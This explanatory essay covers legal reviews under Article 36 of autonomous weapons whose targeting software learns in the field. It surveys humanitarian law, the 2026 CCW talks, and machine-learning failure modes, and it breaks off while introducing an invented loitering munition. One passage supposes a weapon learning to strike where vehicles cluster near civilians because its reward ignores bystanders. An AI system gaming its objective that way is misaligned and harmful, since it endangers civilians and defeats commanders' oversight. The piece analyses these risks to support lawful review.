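# Control measures for autonomous weapons that learn, and how legal reviewers can identify them

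## Learning weapons and the duty to review them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. A person launches it or switches it on, and usually sets the area and kind of target beforehand, but nobody chooses the specific object it strikes. Some designs recognise targets with software that engineers have trained on examples, and such software can in principle keep changing after the weapon enters service.

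International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires most states to assess the legality of a new weapon. States devised this assessment, called a weapons review, for weapons that stay essentially the same after approval. A weapon that keeps learning can change after approval, for example in what it classifies as a tank. Its lawful use therefore depends on control measures, which are technical, operational or organisational conditions that keep its behaviour or use within legal limits. The reviewing lawyer has to work out which measures a given weapon needs, which requires some understanding of machine learning as well as treaty law.

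### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition. Its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons covers any weapon that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use much the same definition. This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, have met it for decades, as have missile interception systems and even landmines.

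Britain's Ministry of Defence once defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the ministry to state that it had no such weapons and no intention of developing any. A reviewer who adopted this definition would find very few weapons to review as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood think it served a political aim.

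They also object to definitions that make learning in use a part of autonomy. A system that can alter its own program in real time, they argue, almost certainly cannot go through the testing that militaries must complete before fielding a weapon, so defining autonomy this way prejudges the debate against autonomous weapons. They make the claim about testing in passing and rely on other people's work for it, so it is better treated as a serious claim to examine than as a finding. Even if that claim is wrong, learning is distinct from autonomy, since a landmine is autonomous without learning and a film-recommendation service learns continually without attacking anyone.

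### Frozen models and field learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Suppose developers want a model that can tell armoured vehicles from civilian lorries in camera images. They collect thousands of images and people label each one. Training begins with parameters set more or less at random. The model assigns scores to a batch of images, and a "loss function" turns the gap between those scores and the labels into a single number. An algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

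θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The computer repeats this update many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on images they held back from training.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to capture regularities in the images that lower the loss. Nobody writes a rule such as "tanks have tracks and a turret", and engineers can seldom work out from the parameters what the model has learned. If most of the lorries in the training images stood on tarmac, the model may have learned to associate lorries with tarmac. Evidence about what a model does therefore comes mostly from testing it, and the results apply to the exact parameter values tested.

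Unless people install an update, a frozen model keeps those values after approval, so the model in use is the one the testers examined. Its outputs still vary with its inputs, and it can still fail badly under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers trained and tested it on and the data it receives in use.

Field learning (also called online or in situ learning) means that a system changes its own behaviour based on data it collects in use. In the simplest case, the update rule above keeps running on battlefield data. Two weapons that left the factory identical can then behave differently after a few different missions. Nobody labels images in the field, so the corrections must come from elsewhere. The system might treat its own most confident predictions as labels, or use a sensor reading taken after a strike.

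People can also change a weapon quickly without field learning. A manufacturer might label footage from last week's missions, retrain the model on it, test the new version and load it onto the next batch of drones by Friday. To an opponent, this looks like a weapon that learns. The difference matters to a reviewer because a person can test a fixed version, reject it or send it to a lawyer before anyone installs it. Field learning offers no such opportunity unless the designers build one in. This difference depends on someone using the opportunity, so if an automated pipeline collects the data, retrains the model and installs the result without anyone checking it, a reviewer would do well to treat the process as field learning, wherever the retraining happens.

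Public evidence does not establish whether any weapon now in service learns in the field. Militaries disclose little about how their targeting software changes, and video of a strike cannot show whether the model behind it was frozen. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This claim concerns the drones' autonomy and does not establish whether they learn. The testing problem that Lundgren and Wood describe gives states a reason for caution, but a state at war may field weapons it has not tested properly.

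The answer also depends a little on how broadly one defines learning. Some image trackers update their stored picture of a target as the weapon closes in on it. They adapt to data met in use, but the adaptation lasts for one flight and doesn't change what counts as a target. A lasting change to target recognition or selection would be more troublesome, but for now it is more a prospect for reviewers to prepare for than a documented practice.

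### The rules an attack must satisfy

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Many of them are also customary law and so bind states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. That last condition matters a great deal for any machine that identifies targets by appearance, because a lorry that is a military objective while carrying shells to the front stops being one when it carries flour to a village the next morning. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked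 either.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker can expect incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. A commander makes that judgement before the attack, using the information available at the time. The answer can differ between a tank in an open field and one parked beside a clinic.

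The duty to take precautions in attack falls on the people who plan and decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

These rules govern particular attacks, but two further bans apply to weapons themselves. One covers indiscriminate weapons, which cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The other protects combatants from weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A separate treaty rule against weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect reflects the same concern. A weapon that complies with both bans, such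 as a rifle, can still be used to commit a war crime.

### Article 36

Treaties ban or restrict a few weapons by name, such as chemical weapons and landmines. General rules cover all other weapons, and Natalia Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), observes that such abstract rules are effective only if states apply them domestically to each new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the weapon's "employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that applies to that state.

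The word "employment" means that the reviewer must consider the weapon's intended use as well as the weapon itself. Because the review covers "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can find a weapon lawful over open desert but unlawful in a town, and approve it on condition that it is kept out of towns. On the usual reading, the reviewer considers normal or expected use and need not anticipate every misuse.

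In Article 36, "new" means new to the state concerned, so a state that buys a forty-year-old missile second-hand must review it. The article does not contain the word "modified", but the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews extends the duty to existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function, and to weapons modified after passing review. This is easy to apply to a new warhead. It is harder to apply to software, because every patch modifies something and no legal office can repeat a full review for each one. It is harder still with a weapon that modifies itself, because nobody submits the change for review.

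When Jevglevskaja wrote, the Protocol had 174 parties, and 22 states remained outside it, including India, Israel, Turkey and the United States, which has signed but not ratified it. Article 36 therefore does not bind the United States as a treaty obligation, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law contains an equivalent duty. Under US policy, however, the Department of Defense has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, before the Protocol existed. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, its 2023 directive calls for a legal review before formal development and another before fielding. Israel presented its own review practice to other governments in 2016.

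Compliance among the states that Article 36 binds looks poor. In 2006 the ICRC could list only nine states that had confirmed having a review mechanism, and one of them was the United States, which Article 36 does not bind. Jevglevskaja's research, which included interviews with national review authorities, raised the number to at least twenty. She infers that most states have no mechanism, but the evidence is only that they have not reported one, and some may rely on reviews carried out by other states. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders have little other evidence. She adds that speakers at UN talks on autonomous weapons invoke Article 36 so often that a lay listener might suppose most of the states present conduct reviews conscientiously. India has been sceptical of such reviews in general, and China and Brazil have doubted their usefulness for autonomous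 weapons.

### When the machine does the targeting

Legal reviews have traditionally focused on whether the weapon itself is banned. A lawyer reviewing a rifle asks whether a soldier can aim it and whether its bullets cause needless injury. Armies rely on training, orders and discipline, rather than the weapon review, to get soldiers to recognise an enemy who is trying to surrender. This works because a person decides whether to fire at the moment of attack.

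An autonomous weapon attacks without a person checking each target. If software alone separates tanks from lorries, its error rate in the terrain and weather where it will operate largely determines whether attacks respect distinction, so someone has to examine that error rate before the attack. Proportionality still depends on a commander, who weighs civilian harm against military advantage before launch. That judgement is only as good as the commander's assumptions about what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. The duty to cancel an attack can be met only if a person or sensor detects that the situation has changed. These legal duties remain with people and states, but people now have to discharge much of their duty in advance, relying on a machine whose performance they have either tested or taken on trust.

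This is why the review includes targeting rules. The wording of Article 36 allows this, since it covers any prohibition in the Protocol, which also contains the targeting rules. On a narrower reading, a review concerns only the inherent nature of the weapon, and applying targeting law is left to the commander. The choice of reading matters little for rifles, but it matters for autonomous weapons. Under the narrower reading, the reviewer approves the weapon because somebody could use it lawfully, and the commander then takes the approval as assurance that the weapon can tell targets apart, which nobody has checked.

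In *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS)* (2021), a chapter of the same book, Jevglevskaja argues that weapons built on machine learning call for a new understanding of how to translate targeting law to autonomous systems and examine it within Article 36. In her view, reviewers must determine when a learning capability counts as novel, so that legal advice arrives early enough to be useful. They must also gain assurance that a complex adaptive system performs accurately and reliably, and identify "a set of requisite control measures". She says traditional reviews do not involve these tasks, or "at least not to the same extent".

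That qualification is needed because attaching conditions to weapons is an old practice. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. A drifting mine is an autonomous weapon by the broad definition, and the one-hour limit is a control measure. A naval officer could check that limit with a stopwatch, and the mine would still work the same way after the test. A weapon that learns in the field may not, so the reviewer has to choose conditions that will hold for behaviour it has not yet acquired, and make sure that learning cannot weaken those conditions. This work differs from testing a fixed mechanism, and Jevglevskaja was right to list it as a separate task.

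### Where the international rules stand

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main forum for writing one has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

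In den Bosch described the contents the following week at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' transcript for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons and affirm that IHL applies to them. They require control and human judgement, list measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and address responsibility and accountability. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had clauses on limiting targets, time and area, and on machine learning that changes mission parameters in real time. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) recorded a complaint that the draft, as it stood in January, recommended legal reviews without requiring them.

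The adopted characterisation may affect what a review has to cover. It includes weapons and other components "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target without operator intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts had required functional integration between weapon and components. Without that requirement, he argues, a sensor or analysis system that merely could supply data for an attack might count as part of the weapon and so need a review under Article 36. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari's reading would be useful for learning weapons, because the part that learns may well run on a server far from the munition.

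On the last day of drafting, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of language requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. A provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack was also removed. The account is second-hand and rests partly on unnamed sources, but Austria complained openly at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late deletions of important paragraphs. The loss of "predictable" directly affects the review of weapons that learn in the field, because a reviewer can no longer cite the elements as requiring predictability. The older ban on weapons that nobody can direct, or whose effects nobody can limit, still partly supports such a requirement.

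The elements are not binding. The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse them and decide what should happen next. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reported. The word "elaborate" was a deliberate choice. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused "negotiate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed during the final night. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome Løvold describes matches the other accounts.

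Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. They argue that governments wrote the existing law with human decisions in mind, and that without common rules each state will interpret it in its own way. Russia replies that IHL already applies in full, that it has seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States favoured voluntary norms and, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, refused the term "human control" in March. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group, Türkiye said it understood the text to create no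 legal standards beyond existing IHL. Britain and China welcomed the report and called for a new mandate that others could accept.

The two camps agree that IHL applies to these weapons, so neither position exempts a state from reviewing them. If anything, national reviews matter more under the view that existing law is enough, because they are the main way a state applies that law to a weapon before anyone uses it. Russia has said that it complies with Article 36, and the United States has one of the longest-established review systems. If Jevglevskaja's inference is correct, most other states have no such system. Until at least 2028, keeping learning weapons within the law will depend on the general rules of IHL and on national reviewers, where they exist, to apply them.

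## How learning can carry an approved weapon outside the law

A weapon can pass an honest review and later behave unlawfully because its surroundings change or because the weapon itself changes. Changed surroundings affect a frozen model as much as a learning one, and people can do a lot to reduce the risk by limiting where they use the weapon and testing it in the conditions they expect. When the weapon itself changes, it may lose an ability, train on its own mistakes, or become unlike other units of its type. A frozen model can acquire these faults only through an update, which people can test first. A weapon that learns in the field can acquire them between missions, even in familiar territory, so the learning itself needs restraints.

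Militaries publish very little about how well their targeting software performs, so nearly all the measurements come from civilian research. The mechanisms should carry over to weapons, whose software learns by the same kinds of algorithm, but the percentages mostly won't, because they depend on the sensor, the data and the number of categories. A weapon that only has to tell armoured vehicles from everything else has an easier task than those in many of the benchmarks below, but hardly any benchmark includes an opponent trying to make the software fail.

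### Unfamiliar conditions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines three relevant forms of distribution shift. Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label shift, the mix of labels, p(y), changes while each kind of object looks the same. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but their correct labels, p(y|x), change.

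Label shift, a change in how common each kind of object is, can leave a weapon unable to distinguish usefully between military and civilian objects even though its error rates stay the same. Suppose a weapon recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for armour. On a road where half the traffic is armoured, about one in ninety of the vehicles it identifies as armoured is civilian. If the front moves and only one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, more than half of those it identifies as armoured are civilian.

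Concept shift occurs when the same object comes to mean something different, as when a lorry that carried shells one day carries flour the next. One example, from the online law and policy journal Just Security, is car bombs, which were a major concern in the wars after 2001 but have hardly featured in recent conflicts. A model that learned from the older data may still treat what it associated with car bombs as a threat, and training it on more images of vehicles won't correct this.

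Shaya (2026) gives recent figures for covariate shift in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Shaya trained a network to name 40 civilian vehicle models in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on further images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in three cluttered scenes (a factory, a town and woodland), where guessing would score 2.5%. A network that saw only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background caused some of the loss, but most of it had some other cause.

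Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away and 26% when it was 45° away. In another test, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicles at a new angle and withheld the other ten. With a 45° gap, the network recognised those ten only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had seen no vehicles from that angle. It misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 vehicles.

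If the familiar vehicles are enemy tanks and the missing one is a combine harvester, that error would lead to an attack on a civilian object. Shaya's results don't show how often this would happen, since every vehicle in the test was civilian and the network had to choose one of 40 names. Confusing two models of van counted as an error in the study but would not matter legally. A weapon's software could also have an "unknown" category, but that helps only if the system's confidence drops when it is wrong.

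A weapon's confidence in its own output may not match its accuracy. Few military figures on this are public, but Air Force Times reported that an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was about 25% accurate in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the figures, blamed training on the wrong data and called the system "confidently wrong". Because the system was experimental and is now five years old, the figures are weak evidence about current weapons. They do show that a military can build a system with this fault and discover it only outside the laboratory.

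Whether a weapon misses real targets or detects false ones matters more to a reviewer than its overall accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports one detector whose overlap with the true targets ranged from 0.608 to 0.001 across four sets of images, out of a maximum of 1. It reports the large drop on an added set showing tiny ships from space. A weapon that failed in this way would mostly miss its targets, which wastes munitions but breaks no rule. False alarms, however, put compliance with the rule of distinction at risk. A commander who sends a weapon into a town relying on tests in open country has probably not done everything feasible to verify the targets, whatever the weapon then hits.

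### Enemy deception

An enemy can deliberately cause a distribution shift through deception. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, describes a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed in May 2025, in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stopped recognising the tanks as military objectives. This was a discussion exercise, so it produced no error rate.

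Camouflage of this kind is a lawful ruse, and it is not illegal for a weapon to miss a disguised tank. But if people, or the weapon's own learning, loosen the description of a tank to include disguised ones, it may also include tractors. A decoy beside occupied houses can draw an attack that harms civilians and gains almost nothing, because the military advantage the commander relied on when judging proportionality never existed. The enemy may be breaking the law by putting civilians at risk, but the attacker must still meet its own legal duties.

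Unlike weather and terrain, an enemy also reacts, so tests against last month's trick reveal little about how a weapon will handle next month's. The Lieber Institute's contributors want forces to be able to update targeting software "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". This is probably the best military argument for field learning, since a weapon could relearn what a disguised tank looks like before a programmer could update it. But the enemy then supplies part of the training data. Unlike a frozen model, which deception leaves unchanged, a learning weapon can retain a false lesson after the enemy has stopped using the trick.

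### Goals that leave out the law

A system that keeps learning needs a score to learn from, either a loss to lower or a reward to raise. Lawfulness is hard to write as a number, so designers will tend to use something they can measure. Suppose they reward a weapon for each vehicle it destroys and subtract a little for each munition it wastes. It might learn that it scores best by waiting until vehicles stop close together, at a fuel station or a crossroads, which is also where people gather. Because the reward doesn't count bystanders, the weapon's score would rise even as civilian harm exceeded the level the commander assumed when judging the attack proportionate.

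The duty to take precautions extends to the means of an attack, so a weapon that changes its method has changed something the commander was supposed to choose. The defence that field learning keeps the goal fixed and improves only the means does not resolve this problem, even though it is true in the example.

There seems to be no public experiment that measures what a targeting system does when its reward is badly specified. The nearest measurement comes from image recognition. Shaya also used MSTAR, a long-established set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which networks score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on those frames still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training goal was to give each image the right name, and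 a network could largely meet it without seeing a vehicle.

This proves that a network could use the shortcut, but not that it does so when given the whole image. However, Shaya cites earlier work by Belloni and colleagues in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% once they removed the ground clutter, so at least one network probably relied on it heavily. A model pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images did even better on the empty frames, at 79.2%, so more radar data didn't remove the shortcut.

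A frozen model can also have this fault, but the fault is then present during the review, and a tester can find it by blanking out the vehicles. A weapon that learns in the field keeps adjusting towards the same faulty score after the review, and may develop shortcuts that did not exist when it was tested.

### Forgetting

A model can lose old skills while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because nothing in the training update protects an ability that the current batch of data doesn't require.

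Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured how much a detector forgot when it was trained on new data. Its task, finding drones in thermal images, is close to a military one. They trained the detector on three collections of images in turn and kept retesting it on the first. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding the drones without raising false alarms. The detector scored 0.673 at first and 0.640 after training on the second collection with a safeguard that penalised it for departing from its earlier outputs. They then trained it on the third collection without any safeguard, and its score on the first fell to 0.068.

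The third collection consisted almost entirely of tiny, distant drones and had no large ones. The detector's score on large drones fell from 0.494 to nearly zero within the first pass through the new images and never recovered. The detector also learned very little from the new collection, where its best score was 0.083.

The third stage barely changed the parameters. On a measure of similarity where 1 means no change of direction, the trained parameters before and after this stage scored 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the harmless second stage. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the old ability faded because the new images didn't reinforce it, rather than because new learning overwrote it. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can't rely on an engineer's assurance that the weapon has "only changed slightly" if this refers to its parameters.

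The third stage was a single run, and people had labelled all the images, which nobody would do for a weapon learning in the field. Only one of the two stages used the safeguard, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between them was due to it. The pattern is still legally worrying, because the detector stopped recognising things that the new data lacked. A weapon at the front sees many armoured vehicles but few ambulances, school buses or soldiers with their hands up, and it must recognise those rarer sights to avoid attacking them. If it forgets what an ambulance looks like, it may violate distinction and the special protection of medical units, whereas forgetting what a tank looks like would make it useless.

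Models that run on computers small enough to fit in a munition can also forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) trained a compact object detector on five tasks in succession and measured 85.3% forgetting when it took no precautions. Some methods can prevent this. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested systems that look for defects in industrial products, and two methods showed no forgetting on one standard benchmark. One kept the main body of its network frozen, and the other stored what it learned about each task separately. A third method replayed old examples during training and lost only 0.023. These results are encouraging, but they come from designs that limit what new data can change, and a factory camera works in much more predictable conditions than a weapon does.

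### Errors that feed on themselves

When a weapon uses its own predictions as training labels, correct predictions help it adapt to local conditions, but wrong ones make it more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

Engineers have tried to steady this process with two copies of the model. A teacher labels the incoming images, a student learns from the labels, and after every step the teacher moves a little way towards the student:

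θ_teacher,new = β θ_teacher,old + (1 − β) θ_student

With the usual setting, β = 0.999, the teacher changes slowly. After n steps, the original model's direct share of the teacher is βⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. By then the student's mistakes have passed into the teacher, so the teacher produces worse labels, and training on those labels makes the student worse.

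In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and bad weather. A model trained only on clean pictures identified 18.0% of the degraded ones. With a simple version of teacher-and-student learning, accuracy rose to 27.3% over one pass through the test images but averaged 7.9% over twenty passes, well below the model that never adapted. The decline began after the second pass. When the researchers kept the teacher fixed, accuracy averaged 31.3% over twenty passes, which suggests that changes in the teacher caused the decline.

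A tester who stopped after one pass would have reported a success. Making the teacher slower only postponed the problem. In a related experiment, a slow teacher (β = 0.9999) did better than a fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse over 100. A weapon that performs well in a two-week trial may therefore still go wrong in the third month.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes model collapse, in which a model that keeps learning ends up giving the same few labels to everything. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats collapse as the fast end of a range that begins with slow drift. If a weapon has two labels, "target" and "not a target", and its model collapses to "not a target", the weapon stops attacking. If the model collapses to "target", nobody can direct the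 weapon at a specific military objective any longer, and it falls under the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

Collapse doesn't always happen. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three self-adapting methods on 256 batches of degraded pictures, and none collapsed. One method's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same kind of noise returned. The test was short, and the pictures fell into only ten categories, so about three in four of the method's own labels were right from the start. This may well explain the difference from Sójka and colleagues, whose model began with more than four in five of its labels wrong. If so, self-labelling is safest where the model already works well and most dangerous after a severe shift, which is also when people are most tempted to use it.

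Learning only from confident predictions would not have rescued the Air Force system Simpson described, which was 90% confident and usually wrong.

In civilian uses, mistakes often come to light eventually, as when a shopper returns the wrong parcel or a driver takes the wheel. Weapons get much less of this feedback. A camera may confirm that a munition hit something and that it burned, but a burnt-out bus and a burnt-out troop carrier can look alike from the air, and the attacker usually can't inspect the wreck. If the system records every hit as a correct identification, it treats each unlawful strike as a good example to learn from. It also learns nothing about the objects it left alone. Compliance with the duty to verify targets suffers most, because the weapon's confidence then rests on its own earlier judgements, which nobody has independently checked.

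### Units that grow apart

Armies buy munitions by the thousand, and those that learn separately will diverge. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), a study of electricity forecasting, describes how copies of one model move toward different solutions when they are updated on different users' data. *Learning Critically* (2025) found that image models also diverge in this way and tend to lose what they had in common.

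Copies of the same system can learn different things even in identical surroundings. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 copies of an AI agent on 13 copies of a simulated island for 30 hours and told them to be curious. Twelve recorded a technique that combines jumping with moving, but the thirteenth never did, and it never set foot on any of the raised platforms. Eight recorded climbing the highest point. Some of what the agents learned was false. One recorded as fact that it couldn't put down a certain rock, and only later discovered that it could. When the researchers deleted a false belief from an agent's notes, the agent performed better.

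An island playground is very different from a battlefield, and these agents had instructions to explore, which no sensible designer would give a missile. The way they learned is still important for reviewers, because they recorded what they learned in text files they wrote for themselves, while the underlying model stayed the same. A manufacturer could truthfully say that such a system uses a frozen model, even though the system would still be learning in the field. A reviewer therefore has to ask what else the system stores and whether that information affects its later behaviour.

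Test scores may not reveal differences in behaviour between weapons that have learned separately. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out that training runs with similar final scores can produce different behaviour, including different ways of failing. Their method made runs far more alike on 18 simulated control tasks, so designers have some influence over how much the behaviour varies. However, they compared runs in the same environment, and weapons in the field would learn in different ones.

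Divergence undermines a basic assumption of weapons review, that an approval covers every unit of a type. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots in *Governable Individuals*, arguing that a name, a version number or even a digital fingerprint of the parameters identifies a fixed system, which no longer exists after a month of learning. They are promoting their own remedy, but the observation does not depend on it. A commander who has seen one munition perform well has weaker grounds for trusting another of the same type. Both the precautions and the proportionality judgement depend on knowing how the particular weapon in use will behave.

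Sharing experience would keep the units alike. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 phone-packing robots pooled what they learned in one common model, and the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. A common model also gives testers a single version to examine, if someone delays its release long enough to test it. But a weapon lacks the kind of confirmation a packing robot gets from detecting whether the phone is in the box. Pooling also needs communications that an enemy can jam, and it sends any mistake in the common model to every unit at once.

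## How reviewers derive control measures from legal rules

The faults that field learning can cause need different remedies. A timer won't correct a model that can no longer recognise ambulances, and retesting the model won't keep the weapon out of a town. A reviewer therefore has to start with each legal duty and identify the measure that upholds it for the weapon under review. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon is lawful but leaves the procedure to them. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) cites two specialists in weapons law who doubt that any single procedure could suit every state, because states differ in their needs, staff and money.

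A reviewer can still put together a workable method from existing parts:

1. List the functions the weapon performs.
2. Match each function to the legal duty it affects.
3. Ask how learning could make the function fail.
4. Choose a measure that prevents, limits or detects the failure.
5. State what evidence would show that the measure works.
6. Judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the measures are in place.
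7. Approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

The idea of reviewing a weapon function by function comes from Damian Copeland, who described it in 2024 as a colonel directing operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force. Safety engineers have methods for finding failures, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC have sorted the possible control measures into types.

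### Copeland's functional approach

In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland describes the traditional review as four steps. The reviewer first decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and second whether any treaty bans or restricts it. The third step is to check it against the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering, and the fourth is to apply any stricter national policy. According to the Lieber Institute's account of US reviews, American military lawyers ask much the same questions and may then recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

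Reviewers can therefore already attach conditions, but these questions do little to help them identify which conditions a learning weapon needs. Copeland concluded in an Australian National University thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, that the traditional process cannot settle whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, because it doesn't examine the targeting rules in detail.

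Copeland's remedy is an extra step, the functional review. It covers the weapon's software, including any AI, and only those functions that targeting rules govern. The engine falls outside it, while recognising a tank falls inside. For a new weapon, the reviewer can take this step before the traditional ones. For an existing weapon that gains AI, it can come afterwards. Copeland suggests that the reviewer should:

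- identify the IHL rules that govern the function;
- identify the standard of compliance the function has to meet;
- identify the operational context in which the weapon will perform it;
- obtain the technical, functional and performance data;
- analyse the legal risk in each context where people intend to use the weapon;
- determine the level of human control that legality requires;
- confirm which people are responsible;
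- identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add to the legal risk.

States are free to design their own version, but reviewers have good reason to set the standard before they see the data. A reviewer who already knows that a developer's result was 94% may be tempted to decide that 94% is enough.

Lawyers need engineers and operators for this step. Together they test each function in hypothetical scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation within the weapon's expected use. If a function passes in one scenario and fails in another, they turn the difference between the scenarios into a condition on the weapon's use.

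Performance data describe the tested version of a weapon, so they may not describe the weapon after it learns in the field. Copeland partly addresses this by spreading the review over the weapon's life. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers about the state's obligations before the design is settled. In the determinative stage, reviewers decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in conflict. In the governance stage, they keep checking its legality while it is in service. The informative stage matters more for a learning weapon than for a rifle, because a lawyer who arrives after the design is finished may find no point at which a person can inspect what the weapon has learned.

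Copeland's list requires a standard of compliance and a risk analysis, but it does not set the standard or give a procedure for discovering how a function might fail. Reviewers must work out both themselves, which is difficult.

### The example munition

An invented weapon with invented figures, the example munition, can show how the steps fit together. It is an anti-armour loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches a box of 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes and may attack once. A commander chooses the box and orders the launch, but nobody approves the individual target. If the munition finds nothing, it flies back.

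The enemy has started covering its tanks with tyres, netting and timber, and the munition's model no longer recognises them reliably. The developer proposes field learning to fix this. During each flight, the munition would adjust its recognition model to the local disguises, treating its own confident identifications as correct. An attack destroys the munition, so it would radio the changes to its launch station before the final dive. The station would load them into the next munition automatically.

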